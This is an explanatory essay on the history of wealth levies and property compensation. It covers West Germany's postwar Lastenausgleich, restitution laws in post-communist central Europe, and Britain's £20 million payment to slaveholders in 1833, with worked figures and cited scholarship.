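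Gerhard Colm and Raymond Goldsmith, economists who had emigrated from Germany after Hitler came to power, wrote the original American plan with the banker Joseph Dodge in the spring of 1946. The Colm-Dodge-Goldsmith plan combined a new currency with levies of 10 to 90 percent on capital, on tangible assets and on capital gains made between 1935 and 1946. Owners could pay in instalments. The money would go into a fund for people who had lost property in the war. The planners expected the fund to replace about 30 percent of most people's losses and all of small savers' losses.

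General Lucius Clay, who ran the American military government, wanted the levies as well as the new currency. He told Washington that a drastic currency reform without them would embitter many Germans and make socialism or other radical ideas more attractive. But officials in the War Department thought the levies themselves were socialist. Dean Rusk, the future secretary of state, then worked there and warned that the United States might go down in history as the architect of a new German socialism. The navy under-secretary feared that Americans might demand a similar levy at home. Hughes thinks this fear of socialism was probably decisive, though the opponents also had better arguments. The levies would burden firms with debts just when they needed to borrow for rebuilding, and arguably Germans should decide on such social reform themselves.

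Washington struck out the levies in August 1946, but Clay had them restored within three weeks by going to the secretary of state, a friend. He then put the whole plan to the council of the four occupying powers, where it stalled (Holtfrerich 2024). The French opposed measures that treated Germany as one economy, and the Soviet government refused a common reform on American terms, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Deutschmark's Real Father*. In January 1948 the Americans tried to make agreement easier by offering a simpler version that postponed the levies indefinitely. The four powers still didn't agree, but the western powers used the simpler version anyway.

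German experts had meanwhile drawn up the Homburg plan, which tied the two parts together again. People who had lost property would have received certificates entitling them to a share of whatever the levies raised, and poorer holders could have claimed a pension at once. Owners would have owed the levies immediately, with 4 percent interest if they asked for more time. The western powers instead told the Germans to pass their own equalization law by the end of 1948.

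They did so on 1 December. Kenneth Royall, the US secretary of the army, ordered Clay to veto the law, and Clay threatened to resign. Royall eventually accepted the law on condition that the Germans stop calling the levy a capital levy and remove every reference to equalizing burdens. The changes made almost no difference to what anyone would pay or receive, but the law did not take effect until August 1949, as the Immediate Aid Act. British officials were embarrassed to make an elected German assembly rewrite its own law while the Allies were supposed to be teaching democracy.

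### What Germans were asking for

By 1950 about eight million people expelled from Germany's former eastern territories and other parts of eastern Europe had arrived in West Germany. Bombing had destroyed about 20 percent of West Germany's housing (Halbmeier and Schröder 2025). Whether a family still had its home depended largely on where it had lived, so it was hard to argue that people had earned the property they still held.

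In 1948 the magazine *Der Leuchtturm* published one of the more radical demands for sharing Germany's war losses, which German History in Documents and Images has translated as *Equalization of Burdens Means Equalization of Wealth*. The writer reasoned that if the war had cost Germany 80 percent of its wealth, everyone should give up 80 percent of theirs. He especially disliked proposals to pay the victims out of future production, because he thought that production belonged to the people who would do the work. He also denied that equalization was communism, arguing that it would strengthen private property and that refusing it would drive desperate people to the communists.

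Most of the people demanding equalization had a more conservative aim than this. Hughes points out that they wanted to restore the prewar distribution of wealth, which was unequal but which they saw as legitimate. In a November 1948 survey in the American zone, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS-Umfragen* (1948), most people approved of equalization but had only vague ideas about how it would work. That left politicians free to argue for four years over whether to pay people according to their losses or their needs.

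### The law of 1952

The *Lastenausgleich* law imposed a 50 percent levy on the net wealth that households and companies had owned on 21 June 1948. It granted small allowances, and owners of war-damaged property paid less or nothing. About 1.5 million households and companies paid, according to *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022).

The payments ran until 1979, so hardly anyone had to hand over half a factory. Each year an owner paid between 4 and 6 percent of the amount he owed, depending on the type of asset. Businesses paid the highest interest and farms the lowest. At 6 percent, the manufacturer in the example paid 3,000 marks a year on his debt of 50,000, or 3 percent of the factory's value in 1948. He could normally pay that out of profits. The Immediate Aid Act had already set the same annual rate of 3 percent for most business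 property.

Spreading the payments made the levy much lighter than its headline rate. Suppose the manufacturer can earn 8 percent a year by keeping his money in the business. Thirty annual payments of 3,000 marks are worth about 34,000 marks at the start, so the levy takes about a third of his wealth. At the lowest payment rate, 4 percent of the debt a year, it would take less than a quarter. Owners who paid early received large discounts.

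Inflation and growth also made the levy easier to pay, because the state fixed the debt in Deutschmarks. Hauser reports that building costs rose by an average of 4.85 percent a year between 1950 and 1990. If the factory's value had risen only at that rate, it would have been worth nearly 400,000 marks by 1979, and the payment of 3,000 marks would have been less than 1 percent of that. The burden would have been even lighter for a firm that shared in the economic boom.

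The law was stricter with people who gained from the cancellation of debts. If a landlord had a mortgage of 50,000 Reichsmarks, for example, the currency reform cut the lender's claim to 5,000 Deutschmarks, but the tenants' rents stayed the same. Without a further rule, the landlord would have gained 45,000 marks at the lender's expense. The law therefore made him keep paying interest and principal on the 45,000 as before, but to the equalization fund. A similar levy applied to companies whose gains on their debts exceeded their losses on what others owed them. Hauser concludes that the two levies took back all of the debtors' gain, but so slowly that they worked more like a special tax.

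The main wealth levy raised about 42 billion marks, the mortgage levy 8.7 billion and the levy on companies' debts 1.8 billion. Federal and state budgets contributed another 61 billion, of which 14 billion came from the ordinary wealth tax.

### Who received the money

Hauser estimates that the fund paid out 115 billion marks in grants and pensions between 1949 and 2001, excluding loans. The largest share, 53 billion, went to pensions, and nearly a million people were drawing need-based support at the start. Compensation for lost homes, land and businesses came to 43 billion. Families also got lump sums for lost furniture and other household goods, eventually 1,200 to 1,800 marks for a single person. For comparison, the average insured worker earned 420 marks a month in 1957.

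The rate of compensation for lost property fell steeply as the loss grew. On the scale in force in 1961, someone who had lost up to 4,800 Reichsmarks was paid the full amount in Deutschmarks. The rate was 80 percent for a loss of 10,000, 40 percent for 50,000 and 25 percent for 100,000. For losses above a million it was 6.5 percent, coincidentally the same share of their savings that savers had kept.

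Claims carried simple interest of 4 percent from 1953, but many people waited years for their money. Refugees often had no papers, so officials had to rely on witnesses to establish what a house in Silesia had been worth. They settled most of the smaller claims by the early 1970s and the last ones around 2003. If the refugee in the example received her 20,000 marks in 1965, interest would have raised the sum to 29,600. After the average rise in building costs, this would have paid for about as much building work as 16,800 marks in 1953, or a third of what she had lost.

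Savers got the least. Expellees with accounts in eastern banks received the same 6.5 marks per 100 as other savers. A 1953 law topped up long-standing savings to 20 percent of their old value, which cost 4.6 billion marks, or 4 percent of all the payments.

### A late repair or a modest transfer?

Albers and colleagues have made the most careful estimate of how the levies changed the distribution of wealth. From 1953, owners declaring their wealth for tax could deduct the levy they still owed. By adding these debts back, the researchers estimate that the levies lowered the richest 1 percent's share of wealth by about 3 percentage points. That is as much as bombing and the dismantling of factories together, and a large part of the total fall of 10.7 points between 1934 and 1952. In the latest version of the study, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (2026), Albers, Bartels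 and Schularick again name postwar taxation as one of the great equalizers of twentieth-century Germany.

The estimate records the debt near the start, before inflation reduced its real value, and leaves out any effect of the levies on investment. It also puts the total burden at only about 10 percent of private wealth, far below 50 percent. Exemptions, reductions for war damage and the many households below the threshold presumably explain much of the gap.

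Changes in asset prices, including the currency reform itself, raised the top 1 percent's share of wealth by only 0.2 percentage points. But the reform also shifted wealth within the middle class, which the top 1 percent's share doesn't measure. Many of the savers who lost and the homeowners who fared well were middle class.

Hughes argues that the Colm-Dodge-Goldsmith or Homburg plan would probably have raised more money than the later settlement did, because both taxed capital gains and would have begun collecting in 1948. Payments would also have reached people while they were destitute and a mark still bought a good deal. France shows that a faster levy was possible. Its 1945 levy charged up to 20 percent on wealth and up to 100 percent on wartime gains, and people paid most of it between 1946 and 1948, according to *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026). But the French bills came to about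 12 percent of a year's national income, whereas Albers and colleagues put the German levies at 21 percent. German owners might not have accepted so large a levy if they had had to sell property to pay it. Albers and colleagues think the long instalments made it politically and economically feasible.

Hauser regards the *Lastenausgleich* as a great achievement of solidarity, but he also thinks it helped to restore much of the prewar social order, because people who had owned more before the war received more. He cites the historians Rüfner and Goschler, who give the boom of the 1950s more credit than the law for integrating the expellees. Even so, families that had lost a modest house or shop got back a substantial part of its value, and elderly refugees got a pension they could live on, though this help came late.

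It did much less to close the gap between savers and owners of real assets. The manufacturer kept his factory and paid the levy out of its income, while a saver who qualified for the top-up still lost 80 percent. The owners also didn't finance the whole fund. About 47 billion marks of its money, not counting the wealth tax, came from general taxes, which savers and refugees also paid. The writer in *Der Leuchtturm* had objected to paying for the war this way.

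## Who got property back after 1989, and on what terms?

The *Lastenausgleich* paid West Germans for property that bombs had destroyed or that now lay behind a border. In central and eastern Europe, most of the property that communist governments had taken still existed when their rule ended. New parliaments could consider restitution, which means returning property to former owners or their heirs, or paying them for it. By then, the fields were usually part of a cooperative or state farm, and other people lived in the houses.

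Legislators had to decide which losses counted, who could claim, whether claimants would get the property itself or a payment, and what would happen to the people using it. They debated these mostly as questions of justice and law, but the answers also determined who gained.

| | Losses covered | Who could claim | What they received | Present users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | From 25 February 1948, with later exceptions | Under the main laws of 1991, citizens living in the country; after 1994–95, citizens living anywhere | The property, or else replacement land or money | State bodies and cooperatives had to hand it over; most private buyers did not |
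| Hungary | From May 1939 | Past or present citizens and some foreign residents | Vouchers for a declining share of the loss | Cooperatives had to give up land for auction |
| East Germany | Under the Nazis, and from 1949 under the East German state | Former owners and heirs, including those who had moved west | The property, or else reduced compensation in bonds | Buyers in good faith kept it |

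Poland passed no general law.

### How the cut-off date divided owners

Most of Czechoslovakia's restitution laws covered only property taken after 25 February 1948, the day the communists took power. The state had already nationalized mines, major factories, banks and insurance companies in October 1945, and confiscated land and other property from those it regarded as enemies (Horák 2024, *Land Restitution in Czechoslovakia and the Czech Republic after 1990*). A family could therefore get back a workshop it lost in 1950, but generally not a factory it lost in 1945.

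Horák objects that the governments of 1945 to 1948 already included communist ministers and violated property rights in much the same way. In 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled that people who had lost property before the cutoff date could not avoid that limit by suing under ordinary property law. Horák thinks restitution thereby legalized some seizures that had been illegal.

The cutoff date was especially hard on Jewish families. The German occupiers had taken their property from 1939, and Czechoslovakia had not finished returning it when the communists took over. Jewish leaders warned the legislators drafting the laws about this, but got no special provision. The usual explanation is that an earlier date might have let in claims from the Sudeten Germans, whom Czechoslovakia had expelled after the war. Kuklík (2018), in *Restitution of Jewish Property in the Czech Republic*, thinks this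 is partly wrong and puts more blame on the rules about citizenship and residence.

Towns got a more favourable date under a separate law of 1991, which gave them back what they had owned on 31 December 1949. Kuklík reports that this caused many problems over Jewish communal property that towns had acquired before then. Parliament made exceptions for earlier losses, in 1992 for some citizens of German or Hungarian origin who had lost land in 1945 and later regained their citizenship, and in 2000 for Jewish property lost between September 1938 and May 1945.

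Hungary's first compensation law covered losses after 8 June 1949. A second law, passed in 1992, covered losses from May 1939, when Hungary adopted its second major anti-Jewish law. A family that had lost a shop in Budapest during the war could therefore claim compensation eight years earlier than a similar family in Prague.

In Germany, the terms depended on when the property was taken. Between 1945 and 1949, under Soviet occupation, the authorities in the east expropriated landowners and industrial firms. The two German governments agreed in June 1990 that these seizures could not be reversed, although a later parliament might pay some compensation. For later seizures by East Germany, returning the property took priority over paying compensation. The heir to a farm seized in 1948 could therefore expect at most money, even if the heir to the farm next door, seized in 1950, could ask for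 the land.

Former owners challenged this in court for 15 years. The European Court of Human Rights' *Von Maltzan and Others v. Germany* (2005) summarizes the German rulings. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted evidence from ministers and officials that the Soviet Union had made the exclusion a condition of unification. The owners later argued that Moscow had set no such condition. The court answered in 1996 that the government had been entitled to judge the Soviet position for itself, a weaker justification than the first. The court also decided that former owners had no stronger claim to land that public authorities still held. They could recover movable property, such as furniture and paintings, although for 20 years museums could go on showing works meant for the public without paying.

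### Who counted as a former owner

Czechoslovakia's first restitution law for individuals, passed in 1990, allowed claims from some "foreign residents" as well as citizens, according to Kuklík. The main laws of 1991 required claimants to be citizens and to live permanently in the country. This excluded many emigrants, even though the laws listed confiscation from emigrants among the wrongs to be put right. In a case on the legal database Lexploria, two brothers had owned a property together. One lived abroad, so he could not recover his half, and the authorities refused to give it to the brother who had stayed.

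The Constitutional Court struck down the residence rule for houses and businesses in 1994 and for farmland at the end of 1995. Emigrants then had until the end of 1996 to claim land, but they still had to be citizens. The first group of laws also excluded companies, so people who had owned a business through shares got nothing under those laws. The main beneficiaries were families who had owned houses, farms, shops, mills or small workshops in their own names.

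Hungarians had three months in 1991 to register claims under the first law, a deadline that favoured people who followed the news and had kept their papers. In Czechoslovakia, claimants could search the archives for free, and officials had to help them.

### Hungary's vouchers

Land restitution nearly broke up Hungary's first elected government. The Smallholders' Party, whose votes the government needed, wanted to return every field to whoever had owned it in 1947. The larger Hungarian Democratic Forum preferred to sell land on the market. Prime Minister József Antall asked the Constitutional Court, which ruled that the state could not treat former landowners better than people who had lost other kinds of property, such as factories. In June 1991, parliament compromised on partial compensation in vouchers (Varga 2013, *The post-Socialist transformation of land ownership in Hungary*).

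Officials valued lost land in gold crowns, a traditional Hungarian measure of its worth, and counted each crown as 1,000 forints. They paid the first 200,000 forints of a claim in full, the next 100,000 at 50 percent, the next 200,000 at 30 percent and the rest at 10 percent, up to a ceiling of 5 million. Someone who had lost land worth 150 gold crowns therefore received vouchers for 150,000 forints. A loss of 1,000 gold crowns brought

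200,000 + 50,000 + 60,000 + 50,000 = 360,000 forints,

or 36 percent of the official value. For a loss ten times as large, the share was under 13 percent.

By the first deadline, about 805,000 people had submitted 3.3 million claims worth roughly 60 billion forints, or $700 million at the 1993 exchange rate. The average was 75,000 forints per person, well within the range that the state paid at full official value. But the WJRO, a Jewish restitution organization, complained that the payments were a small percentage of the property's market value.

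Holders could sell their vouchers or use them to buy state-owned flats, shares in privatized firms, an annuity or land. For the land auctions, each collective farm had to set aside fields of similar quality to those the state had taken. The price started at 3,000 forints per gold crown and fell until somebody bid, with a floor of 500. The person with 150,000 forints could buy land worth 50 gold crowns at the opening price, or 300 at the floor. He had lost land worth 150, so whether he got back more than he lost depended on how many neighbours bid. As in the Russian share auctions, anyone who could keep rivals away stood to gain.

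The main practical advantage of the vouchers was that nobody could claim a particular building or field, so a company that bought a Hungarian factory did not have to worry that a former owner would ask for it back.

### Investors and present users in East Germany

In East Germany, former owners and heirs filed more than a million property claims, according to an early count in Foothill College's *German Unification Case Study*. A company that bought a factory site could not be sure of keeping it until officials had dealt with any claim to it, and the claims became a major obstacle to many purchases. *Property Claims and Investment in East Germany* (Wilhelm 2005) describes property issues as among the most difficult legal problems that unification caused.

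The government responded with the Investment Act of 1990, which let an investor apply for a certificate that gave him valid title ahead of any former owner. In an interview with Aygin (2016), Rodenbach, who had advised the German government on these cases, said that a buyer who promised investment or guaranteed jobs took priority over the owner. The former owner then had to accept money instead of the property. At first the uncertainty remained, because people disagreed about whether a pending claim also blocked a priority sale. The priority rule also reversed the official principle for the property that investors wanted most.

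East Germans who had acquired a house or rights to use land in good faith could keep them. Evicting them would have been unpopular, and the 1990 agreement had promised "socially acceptable" solutions. The former owner instead got compensation, which could be worth far less than the property. Officials normally multiplied the property's 1935 tax value by a fixed factor. They then reduced the part of any claim above 10,000 marks on a rising scale, cutting 30 percent of the amount between 10,000 and 20,000 marks, 80 percent between 100,000 and 500,000, and 95 percent above 3 million. They also deducted anything the family had already received from the *Lastenausgleich*. The state paid in bonds, which it redeemed in five yearly instalments starting in 2004.

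Property prices had risen steeply after unification, so an heir who got a house back was usually much better off than one who got compensation because a good-faith buyer had kept the house. In 2000 the constitutional judges split four to four over the compensation scale, which meant that the law stood. Four thought the state could weigh these claims against the cost of rebuilding the east and the needs of people who had lost their health, freedom or careers rather than a house. The other four objected to the cuts for claims between 90,000 and 500,000 marks, which mostly concerned family houses and small buildings, and wanted these owners to get at least half.

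Taxpayers provided only part of the compensation fund's money. According to Rodenbach, the agency that privatized East German firms had to contribute 1.5 billion marks, and sales of other state property, including forests, raised about €1 billion. Officials eventually completed 99 percent of the claims against East Germany, but only 25 percent of those for property the Nazis had taken, according to a newspaper investigation that JTA reported. They blamed the age of the cases and the lack of documents.

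Czechoslovakia protected private buyers in a similar way. They had to give up property only if they had acquired it from the state illegally, too cheaply or through favouritism, and they then got their purchase price back. State bodies, cooperatives and state farms had to return what they held, but someone who had built on a claimed field could normally keep it. Václav Klaus and his team at the finance ministry had opposed restitution because they expected it to slow privatization. Under the final rules, the state could privatize property only if nobody had claimed it or the claim had failed.

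### How local officials and farm managers gained

Hungarian cooperatives also had to provide land for the people who worked on them. Members were entitled to land worth up to 30 gold crowns and employees up to 20, even if they had never contributed any land. They received shares in the cooperative's other property as well. Many had just lost their jobs, as employment on the large farms fell by 80 percent. They had neither the money nor the machines to farm two or three hectares.

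Varga reports that the leaders of disbanding cooperatives, along with a few relatives and friends, often bought members' land, shares and vouchers cheaply. They acquired large parts of the old cooperatives this way and set up well-funded businesses. The leaders knew which fields and machines were worth having, and the sellers needed cash. By 2005, only 1.3 percent of individual farms were larger than 50 hectares, but these had almost 40 percent of the land. Nearly 90 percent of farms were smaller than five hectares.

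These figures describe farms rather than owners. In Hungary, many people who received land lived in towns or did not want to farm, so they leased it out. A 1994 law also barred companies from owning farmland, so the successors of the old state and collective farms had to rent it. In 2005, companies owned 4 percent of the farmland but used 38 percent. Restitution spread formal ownership widely, but the rent from a hectare or two was too small to make an owner rich.

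In Romania, local officials had power over the return of land. A 1991 law promised families up to ten hectares back, but left local commissions, headed by mayors, to check claims and mark out plots. The old records were unreliable and claims could exceed the land available, so officials had a good deal of discretion. The anthropologist Katherine Verdery, who studied a village in Transylvania, reports in *The Vanishing Hectare* (2003) that officials used this discretion to delay other people's claims and to keep or obtain land for themselves and their allies. Villagers could hold a certificate for several hectares for years without knowing where their land was. Verdery's most detailed evidence comes from one village, so it doesn't show how common this was.

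Czech officials had similar discretion when the original field was no longer available and they had to offer another. Horák says this left a lot of room for corruption, and the Constitutional Court repeatedly criticized the state land fund for arbitrariness or laziness. The government twice tried to pay only money, calculated at 1991 prices, instead of offering replacement land. The court blocked both attempts, in 2005 and 2018.

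### The Czech churches' late bargain

The Czech churches waited longest and probably did better as a result. The 1991 land law barred the transfer of former church farmland until parliament passed a special law on church property. In *Pl. ÚS 9/07* (2010), the Czech Constitutional Court kept the freeze in place and held that parliament's long failure to act was unconstitutional. Town councils and state bodies that held such land could not sell it, so they also had reason to want a settlement.

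The Czech parliament passed a church restitution law in November 2012 with a majority of two votes. *Church Restitution* reports that churches would get back land, forests and buildings worth 75 billion koruna, plus 59 billion in cash over 30 years for property the state could not return. In exchange, the state would phase out its payment of clergy salaries over 17 years. The Catholic Church was to receive 80 percent of the cash, while the small United Methodist Church got a symbolic payment and no property.

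The deal was unpopular in a largely atheist country during an economic crisis. Klaus, by then president, neither signed nor vetoed the law. According to Crane, he feared it would encourage other claims to property taken before 1948, especially by the Sudeten Germans. The government signed agreements with 16 churches in February 2013, and the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 18 senators that May. Private claimants had had to meet deadlines in the early 1990s or lose their rights. The churches were helped by the freeze, and they could also offer the state a way to stop paying their clergy, which it wanted.

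### Poland without a law

Polish governments proposed restitution several times but never enacted a general law. They came closest in 2001, when President Aleksander Kwaśniewski vetoed a bill that would have given claimants half the value of their property. Former owners had to rely on ordinary administrative and civil law, typically by showing that officials had broken the rules in force when they took the property. Owners could therefore be better off if officials had broken those rules than if they had followed them.

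People with good lawyers and old documents had an advantage under this system. In Warsaw, where the authorities had taken over the city's land by decree in 1945, dealers bought claims from elderly heirs, sometimes for token sums, and took possession of buildings where tenants still lived.

Property whose owners had died in the Holocaust without known heirs was a separate dispute. Jewish News' *Poland blocks motion to stop restitution of some property lost during Shoah* describes a draft that would have forbidden officials even to negotiate over it. A lawmaker from the ruling Law and Justice party said the draft was unnecessary because the problem did not really exist.

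In 2021 parliament closed the main route for other claimants by barring challenges to administrative decisions more than 30 years old. Some cases have survived. On 24 February 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that officials cannot automatically dismiss a case while ignoring an old application that nobody properly considered, according to KG Legal's *Compensation for property beyond the Bug River*. The firm, which handles such cases for a living, thinks the ruling could help families who applied in the 1950s or 1960s and never got an answer.

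## Why did Britain pay slaveholders in 1833, and what did the money buy?

Unlike the claimants in central and eastern Europe, who had lost houses, fields and workshops, the slaveholders whom Britain paid in the 1830s had lost the right to own other people. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act on 28 August 1833 and granted £20 million to owners in 19 colonies, including Jamaica and Mauritius. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, estimate that more than 800,000 people were freed. The freed people received no money or land, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay for several years, under a system that Parliament called apprenticeship.

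The grant equalled about 40 percent of a year's government spending, according to Stabroek News' *Britain's debt to slavery* (2013), which converts it to some £16 billion in modern money. Anson and Bennett adjust only for inflation and get just under £2 billion. The larger figure presumably also allows for growth in wages or the economy, so it better reflects how large the payment was for the government at the time.

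### How the owners got £20 million

In the spring of 1833 Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, offered slaveholders a loan of £15 million and twelve years of apprenticeship. The West India interest, a lobby of planters and merchants, got the loan turned into a £20 million gift. Abolitionists got the apprenticeship cut to six years for field workers and four for everyone else. The owners did this well even though their position was weakening. Enslaved people in Jamaica had risen in a huge revolt at Christmas 1831, and the parliamentary reform of 1832 had cost the lobby many of its seats.

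A reform that helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot often fails, because the few have more reason to organize. If the gains are larger than the losses, the winners can in principle pay the losers to drop their opposition and still be better off. In 1833 the main winners were the enslaved, who had no vote and hardly any property. Slaveholders therefore received their compensation as money from British taxpayers and labour from the enslaved.

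Uncertainty can block a reform even when most people would gain from it. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed this in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose a reform would make 51 of 100 voters richer by £5 each and the other 49 poorer by £1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, it would pass. But suppose that only 49 voters know they will gain. The remaining 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which. Each of them can expect, on average,

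(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −£0.76,

so all 51 vote against it. If somebody had imposed the reform anyway, 51 voters would afterwards have wanted to keep it. A guaranteed payment of £1 to each of the uncertain voters would change their minds. It would cost £51, a quarter of the total gain of £206.

Planters in 1833 were in a similar position, because nobody knew whether freed people would stay on the estates or what wages they would accept. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* includes a letter from John Peterson, who presided over St Vincent's governing council, complaining that the money would not cover planters' future costs as employers. Sugar production rose in a few colonies after slavery ended, but planters there could not have counted on that beforehand.

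In several papers from 1992 onwards, Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland compared compensating everyone who loses from a reform at once with reforming in stages. Paying everyone at once is expensive, partly because the government cannot tell who would have settled for less. A government that moves in stages can first buy out those who will settle for the least, and the rest bargain knowing that a later majority may outvote them. People who are unsure how a reform will turn out may also accept a first step they can reverse.

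British abolitionists had worked in stages for decades. *Institutional change* (Engerman, 2012) describes how Thomas Clarkson, an abolitionist leader, weighed attacking the slave trade against attacking slavery itself. Ending the trade interfered less directly with colonists' property, so the abolitionists began there, and some promised to go no further. The trade became illegal in 1808, but slavery lasted another 26 years. Working in stages made abolition easier to pass, but the people still enslaved suffered from the delay.

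Parliament also divided the opposition by making the payments conditional. Section 44 of the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) barred payment to owners in a colony until its legislature had passed adequate laws to put abolition into effect. Slavery would end whether or not a colony cooperated, so an assembly that held out would only delay or lose its own members' money. Barbados and the Virgin Islands were slow to pass their laws, and their owners waited longer for payment.

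### From valuation to award

The commissioners who distributed the money first divided it among the colonies. If N is the number of enslaved people registered in a colony and P is their average sale price there between 1823 and 1830, then the colony's share was

£20 million × (N × P) / (the sum of N × P over all 19 colonies).

Using prices from before the final crisis protected owners from any fall caused by the prospect of abolition. It also made owners' shares depend on local profits. On Engerman's figures, the average price of an enslaved person was £115 in British Guiana, where the soil was fresh, and £45 in Jamaica.

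Mauritius had 68,613 enslaved people at an average price of about £70, for a total of £4.8 million. The commissioners gave the island £2.11 million, or 44 percent of that total. They applied the same percentage in every colony, which implies that they valued the enslaved people in all the colonies at about £45 million.

In each colony, two valuers inspected each estate and swore to a return listing the people on it. The form printed in The Gazette had 16 classes of worker, such as "Inferior field labourers" and "Head domestic servants", with separate lines for children under six and for people too old or ill to work. The commissioners then fixed a rate for each class. The National Archives warns that what owners stated on the forms may have differed greatly from conditions on the estates, since owners filled them in to get money.

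Charles Millien claimed compensation for 474 enslaved people on a plantation in Mauritius. At the island's average price, they would have sold for about £33,200, and 44 percent of that is £14,600. In August 1837 his attorney in London, Archibald William Blane, collected £14,466 in government stock, including some interest, so the valuation of the people on Millien's plantation must have been close to the island's average.

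A claim had to pass through several offices before it was paid. The commissioners issued a certificate, the colonial secretary approved it, and the Treasury sent a warrant to the National Debt Office. Someone then had to collect a second certificate from that office in person and take it to the Bank of England to exchange it for cash or stock.

Most owners in the colonies could not make the journey, so they relied on agents. Anson and Bennett transcribed records of 13,500 payments of stock, worth £3.4 million, mostly to owners in Mauritius and the Cape of Good Hope. More than 8,000 of these payments, worth £2.2 million, went through just ten account names. Agents charged commission, normally 7 percent at one London firm. Many also bought claims outright for less than the claims would pay, as dealers in Moscow later did with vouchers. But these sellers were owed a definite sum, so they knew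 much better than a Russian pensioner what they were giving up.

### A debt that lasted until 2015

The government borrowed £15 million in August 1835 from a group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and issued new government stock for the other £5 million. At about 3.5 percent interest, the full £20 million would have cost roughly £700,000 a year, or between 1 and 2 percent of government spending. Borrowing made the huge payment manageable, much as instalments later did for West German owners under the *Lastenausgleich*. But in Britain taxpayers made the yearly payments, and most revenue came from duties on everyday goods such as tea, sugar and spirits.

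The National Archives says Britain cleared the last of this debt in 2015. Nearly all the slaveholders had received their money by the 1840s, so the date does not mean, as some people think, that their families were still receiving compensation in this century. The debt to investors remained because later governments replaced old bonds with new ones, and by 2015 the bondholders were whoever had bought the stock. The Bank of England (2019) described the 1835 loan, in answer to a freedom of information request, as "rolled over" into the government's ordinary borrowing.

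Parliament also guaranteed the interest from the Consolidated Fund, the state's main account, so investors did not depend on a fresh vote each year. Slaveholders could therefore sell their stock quickly and at a good price. By 1844, recipients and their agents had sold almost all of the £3.4 million in stock that Anson and Bennett traced. Japanese landlords, by contrast, had to hold their bonds while inflation destroyed the bonds' value, and ordinary landlords in Taiwan struggled to find buyers for theirs.

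### Who was paid

Researchers at University College London have built a database from the commissioners' records. McClelland (2020), in *Legacies of British Slave-ownership, 1760-1880*, counts about 47,000 claimants. He puts the number of people enslaved in the British Caribbean at about 670,000, which excludes those in the Cape and Mauritius.

Many of the owners were not rich. In the colonies where owners received stock, around half of the awards were for less than £100, which was the compensation for three to five enslaved people. John Gladstone, father of the future prime minister, was at the other extreme. BBC's *Gladstone family urged to pay slavery reparations to Jamaica* reports that he got more than £100,000 and owned or held mortgages over 2,508 people in Guyana and Jamaica.

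About half of the money went to absentee owners living in Britain, according to an unsigned blog entry, *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (2019). The entry also shows that names in the records can mislead. Henry Phillpotts, the Bishop of Exeter, is listed with three others as receiving £12,700 for 665 people, but the four men were trustees and executors of an earl's will, so the money was not simply the bishop's own.

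Creditors had a strong claim on the compensation. Under the commissioners' rules of March 1834, printed in The London Gazette, whoever possessed enslaved people and appeared in the latest register counted as their owner unless somebody proved otherwise. But debts secured on the enslaved people also applied to the compensation, so if a planter had mortgaged them, the lender could claim the award.

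A case from Nevis shows how little this could leave a slaveholder. Discovering Bristol's *Particulars for compensation claim* describes a claim by Job Ede for 134 people on Colhouns estate. Charles Pinney, from a Bristol sugar family, objected that the estate owed him £200 a year, and two other men held mortgages on it. The average price in Nevis was £39, so the award would have been about £2,300. At 5 percent interest, a permanent income of £200 a year is worth £4,000. Pinney could also recover money from the land, so Ede did not necessarily lose everything. But on heavily indebted estates, abolition mainly let merchants in Britain recover loans that might otherwise have gone unpaid. This may help explain why London's merchants wanted compensation as much as the planters did.

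### Where the money went

It is much easier to find out who received the money than what they did with it. The London researchers have followed recipients into business, politics and the arts, and traced some of the compensation into investments such as railways. But a recipient who bought railway shares in 1845 might have bought them without the compensation. Anson and Bennett think owners sold their stock because they urgently needed cash, which suggests much of the money went on debts and wages.

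*Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) uses the compensation records to measure which parts of Britain had slavery wealth before 1833. Places with more slavery wealth might have industrialized anyway, so the paper looks for differences in wealth that arose by chance. Bad weather on the Atlantic crossing raised the death rate among captives, which reduced traders' profits for reasons unrelated to the towns where the traders' families lived.

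They find that more slavery wealth led to more cotton mills, more manufacturing jobs and higher property values. In their model, slavery wealth raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth, and raised local income by over 40 percent in the places most involved in slavery. People sometimes wrongly cite these findings, which concern the profits of slavery, as evidence about the £20 million. If anything, they suggest that the recipients were already well placed to invest.

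Research on the Cape Colony comes closer to measuring the effect of the payment itself. Owners there received different shares of their slaves' value, for reasons that had little to do with their wealth. In *Legacies of Loss* (2023), Igor Martins, Jeanne Cilliers and Johan Fourie use this variation and find that owners who lost more of their slave wealth died younger, as did their children but not their grandchildren. So compensation seems to have made a difference to the families who got it. Researchers can't make the same comparison for the people who were freed, because none of them received any compensation.

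### Apprenticeship

On 1 August 1834, in most of the Caribbean colonies, everyone aged six or over who had been enslaved became an apprentice. Field workers owed their former owners up to 45 unpaid hours a week until August 1840, while domestic servants and others served until August 1838. In return they got the food, clothing and lodging that owners already had to provide for slaves. Owners could sell an apprentice's remaining labour unless the sale split up a family. Children under six were free at once, but a magistrate could bind a destitute child to the mother's employer until the age of 21.

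An apprentice could also buy out his remaining service at its appraised value, so an owner could collect payment for the same person from both the British government and the apprentice.

*The Price of Emancipation*, Nicholas Draper's history of the compensation, opens with the socialist H. M. Hyndman defending his grandfather's plantations. Hyndman wrote that the law limited slaves there to 45 hours of work a week. The 1833 Act set that limit for apprentices, so he had apparently confused slavery with the apprenticeship system that replaced it.

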